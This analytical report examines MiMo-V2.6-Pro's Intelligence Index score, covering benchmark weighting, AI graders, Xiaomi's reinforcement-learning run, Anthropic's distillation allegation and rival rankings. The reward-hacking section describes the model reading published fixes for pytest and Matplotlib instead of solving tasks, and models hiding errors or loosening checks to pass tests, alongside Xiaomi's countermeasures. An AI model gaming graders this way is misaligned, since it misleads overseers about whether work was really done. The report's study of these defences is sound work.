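A similar shift happened in January, when the top scores fell from 73 to about 50 with the introduction of version 4.0, VentureBeat reported. Readers therefore can't use the published index scores to follow progress over several years. Artificial Analysis addressed this in October with a separate Progress Index, which tracks models "on one continuous scale" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

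Someone who compared MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 46 with the 54 that its predecessor scored in April would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse.

### The dispute over composite scores

Artificial Analysis' case for a single score depends on the idea that models good at one kind of work tend to be good at others. The firm writes on its MiMo-V2.6-Pro page that intelligence "generally translates across use cases", but acknowledges that individual tests may matter more for some uses. If intelligence does translate this way, an average over ten tests is a reasonable first guide for a buyer without time to study each one. The firm also publishes the result of each test.

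Artificial Analysis also offers indices for particular fields, including finance, law, medicine and engineering. These add less information than their number suggests, because the finance and legal indices use the same seven tests, all of which are in the main index. The firm may weight the tests differently for each field, but the legal index still mostly measures general office work and general knowledge.

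#### The choice of tests and weights

The weights are a judgment about what matters, and no experiment can show that AA-Briefcase should count for 15% and AA-LCR for 5%. The firm says it aims to reflect real-world use and make gaming harder, but many other sets of weights would fit those aims equally well.

AA-Omniscience shows how much this can matter. In January, Google's most accurate model got 54% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to VentureBeat. Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% right, with a hallucination rate of 58%. The table shows how many index points each model would earn from this test under three sets of weights, of which the first two are real and the third is hypothetical.

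| Weights for accuracy and non-hallucination | Google's model | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% and 6.25% (v4.0) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 10% and 5% (v4.2 and v4.3) | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 15% and 0% | 8.1 | 6.5 |

The September revisions also changed the order at the top. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2, but three days later both had 53 on version 4.3, which changed only 15% of the index's weight. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from four points to six between the two versions.

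Different testing firms can also rank the same models in opposite orders. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, the home page of a rival testing company, listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 68.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1% on 6 October. Three weeks later, Astra was seven points ahead of Argon on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. The two firms use different tests and may have run the models at different settings, so both rankings could be right. But a buyer who saw only one could easily assume that its order holds generally.

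Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) raise a more basic disagreement about what kind of work a general benchmark should cover. In *GDPx*, they call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from a list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and think a benchmark for tracking the best models should concentrate on those. Their criticism applies to GDPval-AA, which covers 44 occupations. The argument seems reasonable for people who follow the most advanced models, but less so for a company that wants help with ordinary office work. They also have an interest in the question, because they were promoting a competing benchmark.

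#### AI graders

AI models grade the tests that make up 65% of the index. For 30%, the grader only has to check whether an answer matches the correct one, which is fairly easy. For the other 35%, which comes from AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA and GDP.pdf, it has to compare two pieces of work or decide whether a submission meets a criterion. These judgments leave more room for error, and a grader might rate work higher if it resembles its own.

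Artificial Analysis has several safeguards against such a preference. For AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA it uses three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On GDPval-AA, the judge isn't told which models it is comparing. Each item on an AA-Briefcase checklist goes to the same judge for every model, so the standard for that item is the same for all of them. GDP.pdf has only one judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and OpenAI's models took the first two places on that test. That result is weak evidence of bias, because the judge checks specific criteria and isn't told whose answer it is grading.

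The firm has looked for bias directly in Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test outside the index, and found very little. That is reassuring, but Harvey LAB-AA uses a stricter procedure than AA-Briefcase. All three judges grade every criterion and the firm averages the results, whereas on AA-Briefcase a single judge decides each check.

The August change of graders gives a rough idea of how much the choice of grader affects scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) made GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for three tests, selecting it for its strong agreement with human judgment, and updated τ³-Banking at the same time. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models.

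Agreement with humans also doesn't help if the grader lacks the information it needs. The judges who check AA-Briefcase submissions against the checklist don't see the source files. They are instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well-formed, without confirming what the cited files contain. A model could therefore invent a plausible figure, attribute it to a real spreadsheet and still pass, unless the checklist gives the correct number. AA-Briefcase has no check for invented content, though the firm has since added one to Harvey LAB-AA, after the legal AI company Harvey found that human experts cared a great deal about such errors.

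#### English and text

The index is mainly in English, and the firm's separate multilingual index consists of about 400 multiple-choice questions per language. Neither gives much idea of how well a model would handle an AA-Briefcase project in Chinese, a natural question about a model from Xiaomi.

Image input also has little effect on the score. Artificial Analysis leaves out the image questions in Humanity's Last Exam to compare all models on the same questions. On GDP.pdf, models that accept images get the pages as images, and the others get only the extracted text.

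## How Xiaomi trained the model, and Anthropic's allegation about Claude

MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46 on version 4.3 of the index, up from 26 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has the same number of total and active parameters. Xiaomi describes the training in a technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), and attributes most of the improvement to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

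Eleven days before the release, Anthropic accused Xiaomi of secretly using Claude to produce training data.

### What a gain of 20 points means

The new score is about 1.8 times the old one, but this ratio doesn't measure how much more intelligent the model is, because it depends heavily on how hard the tests are. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Xiaomi's score rose from 1.5% to 34.9%, a ratio of about 23. On the easier edition 2.1, the same two models scored 65.2% and 89.9%, a ratio of about 1.4.

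The difference in points is more informative, because it is a weighted sum of the gains on the individual tests. Xiaomi published results for both models on three tests that are in the index or closely resemble one that is:

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Weight in v4.3 | Approximate gain in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 1.5% | 34.9% | 10% | 3.3 |
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 1107 | 1673 | 10% | 2.8 |
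| AutomationBench | 16.0% | 53.1% | 5% | 1.9 |

These three tests make up a quarter of the index but account for about 8 of the 20 points. The AutomationBench figure is the least certain, because Artificial Analysis uses its own private set of tasks. All three tests are agentic, and Xiaomi aimed nearly all of its new training at agentic work.

### Training before the RL run

Xiaomi pretrained the network on 30 trillion tokens. The first 27 trillion were text only, and the rest also included images, video and audio. Xiaomi doesn't say whether this was a new network or a continuation of MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

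Xiaomi then prepared the model for agentic tasks in a stage called mid-training. The training data included records of agents doing programming, office, visual and research work, as well as whole code repositories. Xiaomi trained mostly on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and then extended the limit to a million.

Xiaomi also changed the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters after each batch of examples. In early experiments, the usual choice, AdamW, had become less efficient as batches grew, so Xiaomi switched most of the network to a variant of Muon, a newer optimizer. It also trained the model to work with parameters stored at about four bits each, which reduces the computing resources needed to generate text.

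A short round of supervised fine-tuning followed, in which the model learned to imitate example solutions.

### The RL run, step by step

Each step of the run used 1,568 tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, producing 25,088 trajectories per step. A trajectory is one complete attempt, including the model's reasoning and tool use. The run had 30 steps, for a total of about 750,000 trajectories.

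The trajectories averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, so each step used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens and the whole run about 80 to 110 billion. Programming made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and following instructions in long contexts 3%.

The model learned from differences among the 16 attempts at the same task. In the simplest case, an attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and Xiaomi subtracts the group's average:

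advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass. The average score is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Xiaomi filtered out such groups, so the model must have made more attempts than the 750,000 it trained on.

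The average duration of an attempt varied by a factor of 66 across 25 sources of tasks. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, Xiaomi paused the unfinished ones once it had enough finished attempts for a batch, updated the model, and let the new version continue them.

Xiaomi also varied the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. A model trained in only one harness might learn habits that don't work in others. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi trained a model in four simple harnesses and tested it in three others, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Its average score in those three on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from about 50% to 66%. This is encouraging for the index score because outsiders test the model in software that Xiaomi doesn't control.

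The run took less than six days and cost $2.62 million, according to ClawBeat. That is about $3.50 per trajectory. Generating the attempts took 43.8% of the money, training on them 43.5% and grading 12.7%. The same stage for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost $0.9 million.

### How Xiaomi graded the attempts

For programming tasks, a program can test whether the finished code works. Two solutions that pass can still differ in quality, so Xiaomi also used AI graders.

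For some tasks that the model usually solved, an AI agent studied earlier attempts and wrote a checklist. A grader then used it to score each new attempt on the solution and on how the model had worked:

reward = test result × solution score × behaviour score

The test result is 0 or 1, so code that fails earns nothing, however tidy it is. Code that passes and has scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72.

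For the other programming tasks, the grader compared all the attempts in a group and ranked those that passed. Xiaomi then shifted credit from the weaker solutions to the better ones. In the earlier example, the four passing attempts have a total advantage of 3. If the grader halves the credit for two of them, the formula scales all four back up to a total of 3, which gives the better two +1 each and the weaker two +0.5 each. Without the scaling, the penalties for failed attempts would outweigh the rewards, which can make training unstable.

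Xiaomi tested this second method by training Flash on programming tasks with and without the comparisons, in batches of 128. With them, the pass rate kept rising up to step 52. Without them, the attempts quickly became longer, more of them hit the length limit and the pass rate was hard to improve further. Xiaomi's code reviews also found that models trained without the comparisons more often hid errors or loosened checks to pass the tests.

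The comparisons clearly helped in that experiment. But the experiment used the smaller model and only one kind of task, so it can't show how many index points they added to Pro's score.

### Why Xiaomi froze the router

If the router spread the work evenly, each of the 384 experts in a layer would process about 2% of the tokens. Large imbalances waste computing power and can make individual chips run out of memory.

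Xiaomi compared two RL runs of the Pro model, one with a router that could learn and one with a frozen router, whose parameters stayed fixed. It measured the load in one layer over the first 20 steps:

| | At the start | Learning router after 20 steps | Frozen router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on the busiest expert, compared with the average | 6 times | 16 times | about 5.5 times |
| Share of experts with less than a tenth of the average load | 0.5% | 22% | about 1% |

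At 16 times the average load, a single expert was processing a third of all tokens, while more than 80 others did almost nothing.

To find the cause, Xiaomi took the model from step 20 and restored only the router's original parameters. The load became almost as even as before, and the benchmark scores didn't change. The router's drift hadn't improved the model, so freezing the router didn't measurably hurt performance. This was the most convincing of Xiaomi's ablations because it changed one thing and then reversed it. It supports freezing as a way to keep training stable, but it isn't evidence that freezing raised the score.

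### How Xiaomi countered reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high grade by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. In Xiaomi's programming tasks, the model often had to repair an old version of a public program whose fix was already online. In one case, it had to fix a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, and it installed a newer release and read the solution there. In another, it downloaded the latest code of Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts.

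Xiaomi took several precautions. During mid-training, it showed the model examples of its own hacking, rewritten so that the model noticed the mistake and returned to the task. It also removed leftover files that revealed solutions, deleted the later history of each project and restricted network access.

A separate AI agent then searched the tasks for loopholes and found many that Xiaomi had missed. Xiaomi repeated the cleaning until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit. During the run, the AI grader also checked for hacking and set the reward to zero when it confirmed a case.

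Cybersecurity tasks needed a different defence. The model had to make a program crash through a particular flaw, but complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the grader accepted only crashes of the right type in the right place in the code.

Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout the run. That could still mean up to 15,000 trajectories, and the figure excludes any hacks the grader missed. Testing by an outside firm like Artificial Analysis gives some protection, since a trick that fools Xiaomi's graders won't necessarily work there.

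### How much of the gain came from RL

Xiaomi doesn't separate the effect of RL on the index score. The best clue is DeepSWE, which is not in the index but has results from several stages of training:

| Model or stage | DeepSWE v1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 19.0 | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro at the start of the RL run | 58.4 | +39.4 |
| At the end of the RL run | 72.6 | +14.2 |
| Released model | 71.9 | −0.7 |

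Almost three quarters of the improvement on this test came before the six-day RL run that Xiaomi presents as its main achievement. Before that run, the new model already scored three times as high as the finished MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The later points may have been harder to gain, and RL may have contributed more on other tests.

The earlier gain could have come from the agentic material in mid-training, the new optimizer, the supervised fine-tuning, or some combination of these. Xiaomi reports no experiment that separates their effects. It also didn't put MiMo-V2.5-Pro through the new RL run, which would have been the most direct test.

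After the RL run, Xiaomi trained several specialised versions of its model and used them as teachers for the final one. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Xiaomi did this to add skills that are hard to grade automatically, such as developing long games and doing scientific research. Some of the teachers had learned from what Xiaomi calls high-quality synthetic demonstrations, and the company doesn't name the model that wrote them.

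### What the $2.62 million leaves out

The sum covers only the RL run, not pretraining, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning or the final stage with the teachers. Pretraining was probably a larger expense than the RL run because it used about 300 times as many tokens, even though each RL token costs much more, since the model has to generate long attempts before it can learn from them.

Preparing the run also cost money. Xiaomi had to build thousands of simulated work environments, have AI agents attempt and check the tasks, and pay data suppliers for some of them. The failed experiment with the learning router added to the cost. If it used batches of the same size, its first 20 steps would have cost about $1.7 million.

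Xiaomi also does not explain how it priced its computing power. It says it used thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, but does not give the number of hours or the hourly rate. The $2.62 million figure is useful for comparing stages of Xiaomi's own training, but it is not the cost of developing a model that scores 46.

### What outsiders can check

Along with the model, Xiaomi released parts of its training setup, including the RL software, a log of the training run, simple harnesses and roughly 7,000 tasks with their graders. About 3,000 of the tasks are in programming, 2,000 in web design, 1,000 in cybersecurity and 1,000 in office work.

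Outsiders can use these to look for loopholes in the graders and to test whether the method works on other models. They can't repeat the full run, which had room for about 47,000 tasks, so the 7,000 can cover only part of it unless Xiaomi reused tasks many times. Few could afford an experiment of that size anyway.

Xiaomi also released a small model for such experiments. It took Qwen3.5-9B, a model from Alibaba with nine billion parameters, and trained it to imitate MiMo. It then applied RL using the released tasks:

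| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | After imitating MiMo | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder programming) | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |

RL improved the results on all eleven tests that Xiaomi reports, including these four, but imitation produced the larger gain on eight of the eleven. A small model has more to learn from a stronger teacher than a large one does, so the proportions may not apply to Pro. Still, the experiment shows how much a model can gain from distillation, which is what Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of doing with Claude.

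### What Anthropic alleges

Distillation is common and often legitimate. Anthropic objects to what it calls illicit distillation, meaning large, covert campaigns to copy a model's abilities without permission. It made its accusation in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on abuse of Claude published on 10 September 2026.

According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved conversations and coding sessions between its MiMo models and their users, then replayed them to Claude. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 exchanges over 20 days in March and April. It said they were sent from more than 1,500 accounts through proxy services, which hide where a request comes from. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave its users Claude's answers as if they were MiMo's.

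Anthropic alleges that Claude rebuilt developers' working environments from the records of their sessions, tidied up long conversations, wrote both sides of new ones and judged the quality of answers. It says Xiaomi used the results for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's technical report says its programming tasks came from public code, employees' requests, other public collections and licensed suppliers. It mentions Claude models only as rivals in the benchmark results.

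Anthropic also raises a privacy complaint. It says the replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users, in at least a dozen languages. Many of those users had reached MiMo through services that pass requests on to different developers' models.

Anthropic also suggests that Xiaomi may have offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free to collect such sessions. Its evidence is that most of the activity began as the free trial was ending. That timing fits the theory, but a free trial is also a common way to attract users.

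Xiaomi's alleged campaign was much smaller than those of its Chinese rivals:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

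Anthropic can see the traffic to its own service, and it says it attributes these campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence". But it published no account names, network addresses or sample requests for the Xiaomi case, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Its account is detailed enough to take seriously, but so far the allegation rests only on Anthropic's own statements.

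### The replies, and the US advisory

Xiaomi does not appear to have answered the accusation publicly. On 9 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called similar accusations from the US government groundless and described distillation as a common practice that US companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic published its report the next day, so the statement was not a reply to its specific claims about Xiaomi, such as the use of customers' conversations.

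The US accusations came in an advisory of 8 September from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai as the companies responsible. The advisory doesn't mention Xiaomi, so it can't independently support Anthropic's claim, though the omission doesn't clear Xiaomi either.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on abilities taken from American models. The committee was judging Chinese developers as a group, so its conclusion doesn't show what happened at Xiaomi.

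### What the allegation would mean for the score

Anthropic's report says only that Xiaomi wanted the data from the 400,000 exchanges for future models, and doesn't mention MiMo-V2.6. Some coverage still connected the exchanges directly to the new model. Goodtech's *Xiaomi publie MiMo-V2.6 en open source sur fond de plagiat de Claude* (2026), for example, presented MiMo-V2.6 as a model accused of plundering them.

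Xiaomi began public testing of MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 23 April, so it could have used the data in that model, in MiMo-V2.6-Pro or in both. If both models benefited equally, the data would explain little of the 20-point difference between them.

The amount of data doesn't settle the matter either. When Xiaomi trained the small Qwen model to imitate MiMo, it used 27.2 billion tokens of model output. To match that, Claude would have had to produce about 68,000 tokens in each of the 400,000 exchanges, which is implausibly long for a typical answer. But Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A working RL environment that Claude helped build could also be reused many times.

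Even if the allegation is true and the data went into MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the score of 46 would still describe how the model performed on the tests. Distillation changes how a model acquires its abilities, but it doesn't give the model the answers to private questions. Xiaomi's explanation of the gain would be weaker, however, because some of the gain would have come from Claude. Any estimate of what it took to achieve the score would also leave out the cost of developing Claude.

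One of the three models that judge AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA is Anthropic's. If it favours work that resembles Claude's, training on Claude's answers could raise MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score. The effect would probably be small, because the other two judges come from other companies.

The allegation also does little to explain Xiaomi's lead over other open-weight models, because Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models had shared first place until September, are accused of doing the same thing on a much larger scale.

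## 21 September 2026: the score of 46 and the rivals' scores

MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46, one point more than GLM-5.3 and two more than Kimi K3, the two open-weight models that had shared the lead until September. The best proprietary models scored seven points higher than MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The table gives scores on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index and, where the source states it, the reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

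| Model | Maker | Status | Reasoning effort | Score (v4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Proprietary | max | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Proprietary | max | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Proprietary | max | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Proprietary | – | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | Proprietary | max | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Proprietary | max | 47 |
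| **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | Xiaomi | Open-weight | reasoning on | **46** |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | Proprietary | – | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | max | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open-weight | max | 44 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | Proprietary | high | 44 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | Open-weight | – | 42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Proprietary | – | 41 |
| Qwen3.8 Max, downloadable version | Alibaba | Open-weight | – | 40 |
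| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open-weight | – | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Pro | DeepSeek | Open-weight | – | 36 |

Most of these scores come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3 and from Franzen's report on the day of the release. A few, including Xiaomi's, are from version 4.3.2, but the small revisions between the two versions seem to have had little effect. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* lists scores of 42 and 26 for those two models on version 4.3.2, the same as they had on version 4.3.

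Six releases scored higher than MiMo-V2.6-Pro, all from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Unless another strong model came out between 7 and 21 September, Xiaomi's model was joint seventh, and Xiaomi was joint fourth among developers. Both ties were with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which Franzen calls xAI.

### Reasoning effort

The effort setting can affect the score more than the choice of model. Kimi K3 scored 44 at max effort and 30 at low effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs Grok 4.3*. This 14-point difference is twice the gap between MiMo-V2.6-Pro and the best proprietary models.

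More effort doesn't always raise the score, though. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs K2-V2* gives Grok 4.6 a score of 35 at low effort, 43 at medium, and 44 at both high and xhigh, the highest setting.

The table therefore mostly compares models at or near their best. Someone who runs Kimi K3 at low effort to save time will get much weaker results than its place in the table suggests. Companies also don't standardise the names of their settings, so max effort may involve much more thinking in one company's model than in another's.

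### The proprietary models in front

Xiaomi reported a score of 46.32 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. 凤凰网 gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 52.8 and Claude Opus 5's as 50.7, which puts them about 6.5 and 4.4 points ahead.

About half of Astra's lead came from two agentic tests that make up only 15% of the index:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Astra's lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 59.1% | 34.9% | 2.4 |
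| AutomationBench | 68.5% | 53.1% | 0.8 |

MiMo-V2.6-Pro's results in this table are from Xiaomi's technical report, so the AutomationBench comparison is again only approximate.

凤凰网 wrote that Xiaomi's model could match Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on most agentic benchmarks. The model did not match them on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus 5 scored 49.0% and Sol scored 39.9%.

The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, both scored 53. Fable 5.1 did better than Astra on AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects, and on SciCode, which tests scientific programming. Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. It completed 41.6% of the AutomationBench-AA tasks in full, compared with 32.1% for Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Opus 5.

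The gap between the best proprietary and the best open-weight model grew from three points in late August to seven on 21 September, mostly because the new tests were harder. Claude Opus 5 was three points ahead of GLM-5.3 on version 4.1.1 and six points ahead on version 4.3. Within version 4.3, the gap between the best proprietary and the best open-weight model narrowed slightly, from eight points on 7 September to seven on 21 September.

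### Grok and Gemini

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on the same day as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and both models scored 46. Grok 4.7's predecessor, Grok 4.6, came out in August and scored 44.

The headline in 凤凰网 says that Xiaomi's model finished off Grok 4.7. The article also quotes an AI blogger called Chubby, who first praised Grok and then called MiMo "Better than Grok 4.7, much cheaper". The index supports only "much cheaper", because the two models tied on intelligence. The argument for MiMo rests on its price and its downloadable weights.

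Xiaomi's model also scored five points higher than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models, so this isn't a lead over Google's best model.

### The other open-weight models

GLM-5.3 scored 45 on version 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)とGLM-5.2 (max)*, and Kimi K3 scored 44, so Xiaomi needed 46 to take first place. 凤凰网 lists Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max among the models that MiMo-V2.6-Pro beat but omits GLM-5.3, which came closest.

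Artificial Analysis also gives GLM-5.2, the leader in June, a score of 39, but marks it as an estimate because the model had no result on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The estimate looks too high. GLM-5.2's results on the other tests add up to about 34 index points at most. It would have needed to solve roughly half of the Terminal-Bench tasks to reach 39, and the newer GLM-5.3 solved only 42%.

Qwen3.8 Max's score of 40 is for the reduced model that people can download. At launch, the API model was one point behind Kimi K3 on version 4.1 of the index, while the downloadable model was four points behind on version 4.3. The larger gap may be due to the downloadable model's shorter context window, which could have lowered its score on long tasks, or the new tests may have suited it less.

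DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 39, three points more than V4.1 Pro, although Flash is the smaller and cheaper line, as at Google. The most likely explanation is that the Flash model was newer. The announcement of 7 September lists a "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813" with a score of 36, which is probably the model that Franzen calls V4.1 Pro, and 0813 appears to be a date, 13 August. The announcement doesn't mention V4.1 Flash, although its score would have made it the fifth-best open-weight model at the time. Artificial Analysis probably added it during the next two weeks.

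Franzen's headline describes MiMo-V2.6-Pro as "Better than DeepSeek". It scored seven to ten points higher than DeepSeek's two models, but DeepSeek was no longer the strongest rival. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max and two Z.ai models also scored higher than both DeepSeek models.

Xiaomi's model did not lead the other open-weight models in every ranking. On Design Arena, a website where people vote on designs made by AI models, it came third among open-weight models and eighth overall in the general chat category, according to 凤凰网. It ranked above Claude Opus 5 there, although Opus 5 scored more than four points higher on the Intelligence Index. In the website category, it came second among open-weight models and fourth overall. Design Arena measures how much people like the look of a result, which counts for only a small part of the Intelligence Index.

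### Which tests produced the lead

GLM-5.3 is the best model for a detailed comparison because it was the closest open-weight rival. The table shows its result on each test in index points, calculated using the weights and the Elo formula from the section on the September revisions.

| Test | GLM-5.3's result | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 1515 Elo | 7.6 |
| GDPval-AA | 1676 Elo | 5.9 |
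| AutomationBench-AA | 62% | 3.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% | 4.2 |
| SciCode | 59% | 5.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 4.2 |
| GDP.pdf | 11% | 1.1 |
| CritPt | 19% | 1.9 |
| AA-LCR | 80% | 4.0 |
| AA-Omniscience | 14 on its own scale | about 7.1 |

The last figure is 45 minus the sum of the other nine. Artificial Analysis reports AA-Omniscience on a scale from −100 to 100, where wrong answers cancel out correct ones, but the index uses accuracy and the hallucination rate instead.

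Xiaomi's technical report allows a direct comparison on three of these tests, all of them agentic:

| Test | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GLM-5.3 | MiMo's lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 1673 Elo | 1676 Elo | 0.0 |
| AutomationBench | 53.1% | 62.2% | −0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 34.9% | 42% | −0.7 |

MiMo-V2.6-Pro was level on the first test and behind on the other two, which left it 1.2 points down. It still finished about 1.3 points ahead overall, so it must have gained about 2.5 points on the remaining seven tests. This is surprising because Xiaomi aimed nearly all of its new training at agentic work.

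One of those seven, AA-Briefcase, is also agentic and has the largest weight in the index. But it is unlikely to explain the whole 2.5 points, because that would require MiMo-V2.6-Pro to have a rating of roughly 1850, about 330 Elo points above GLM-5.3's. The best rating on the test in July was 1574.

GDP.pdf, the test on long professional documents, probably accounts for some of the lead. GLM-5.3 accepts only text, so it received text extracted from the documents and scored 11%. MiMo-V2.6-Pro accepts images, so it could also use the charts, tables and layout. Every ten percentage points on this test add one point to the index.

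This reasoning holds only if Xiaomi's results are close to the ones Artificial Analysis used for the index. Different software around the model or a different set of tasks can change a result by several percentage points. If MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored higher on Terminal-Bench in Artificial Analysis' runs than in Xiaomi's, for example, less of the lead came from the other seven tests.

#### Kimi K3

GDPval-AA doesn't explain the lead over Kimi K3 either. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a rating of 1668 in July, five points below MiMo-V2.6-Pro's. The three leading open-weight models were within eight Elo points of each other on this test, and with an eight-point gap the higher-rated model should win only about 51% of comparisons. The firm has since replaced the judges, so even the order of the three models is uncertain.

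Kimi K3's AA-Briefcase rating of 1543 was the second highest when Artificial Analysis (2026) published it in July, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1574. That rating is worth 7.8 index points, slightly more than GLM-5.3's. On AA-Omniscience, Kimi K3's accuracy of 46% and hallucination rate of 51% are worth about 7.1 points, the same as GLM-5.3's. Together with GDPval-AA, these tests account for almost half of each model's score, and the two models were nearly equal on them, so most of the one-point difference between their scores must have come from the other seven tests.

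#### Grok 4.6

Grok 4.6 scored 66.7% on AutomationBench-AA, the second-highest score in the announcement of version 4.3, after GPT-6 Astra. This put it about 0.7 index points ahead of MiMo-V2.6-Pro on that test. MiMo-V2.6-Pro finished about two points ahead overall, so it must have gained roughly three points on Grok 4.6 across the other nine tests.

Artificial Analysis' indices for particular fields also show that Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 had different strengths, although both scored 44 overall:

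| Field | Grok 4.6 (high) | Kimi K3 (max) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 49 | 47 |
| Strategy and operations | 52 | 51 |
| Legal | 52 | 49 |
| Healthcare and medical | 45 | 45 |
| Engineering | 45 | 43 |
| Economics | 54 | 53 |

Grok 4.6 was ahead or level in every field. Of the ten main tests, only SciCode is missing from all six of these indices, so Kimi K3 may have made up the difference there. Rounding and small changes to the tests between the two sets of scores could also explain part of it.

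### How much a gap of one or two points means

Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* gives 95% confidence intervals for AA-Briefcase ratings but none for the index score. The only margin the firm has given for the index is Hill-Smith's target of plus or minus one point. A rough calculation can check that figure.

#### The error of a weighted sum

Suppose each test result differs from its true value by a random error e, which is zero on average. The error of the index is then:

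index error = 100 × (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₁e₁₁)

The variance is the average of the squared error. Squaring the sum produces terms such as w₁²e₁² and cross terms such as 2w₁w₂e₁e₂. If the errors on different tests are independent, the cross terms average out to zero. Only the squared terms remain:

variance of the index = 100² × (w₁²V₁ + w₂²V₂ + … + w₁₁²V₁₁)

V is the variance of each test result. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the error. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

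Because the weights are squared, a test with a weight of 10% adds four times as much variance as an equally noisy one with a weight of 5%.

#### A test of 66 tasks

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro solved 34.9% of them in Xiaomi's results. A single pass-or-fail task has a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing:

0.349 × 0.651 = 0.227

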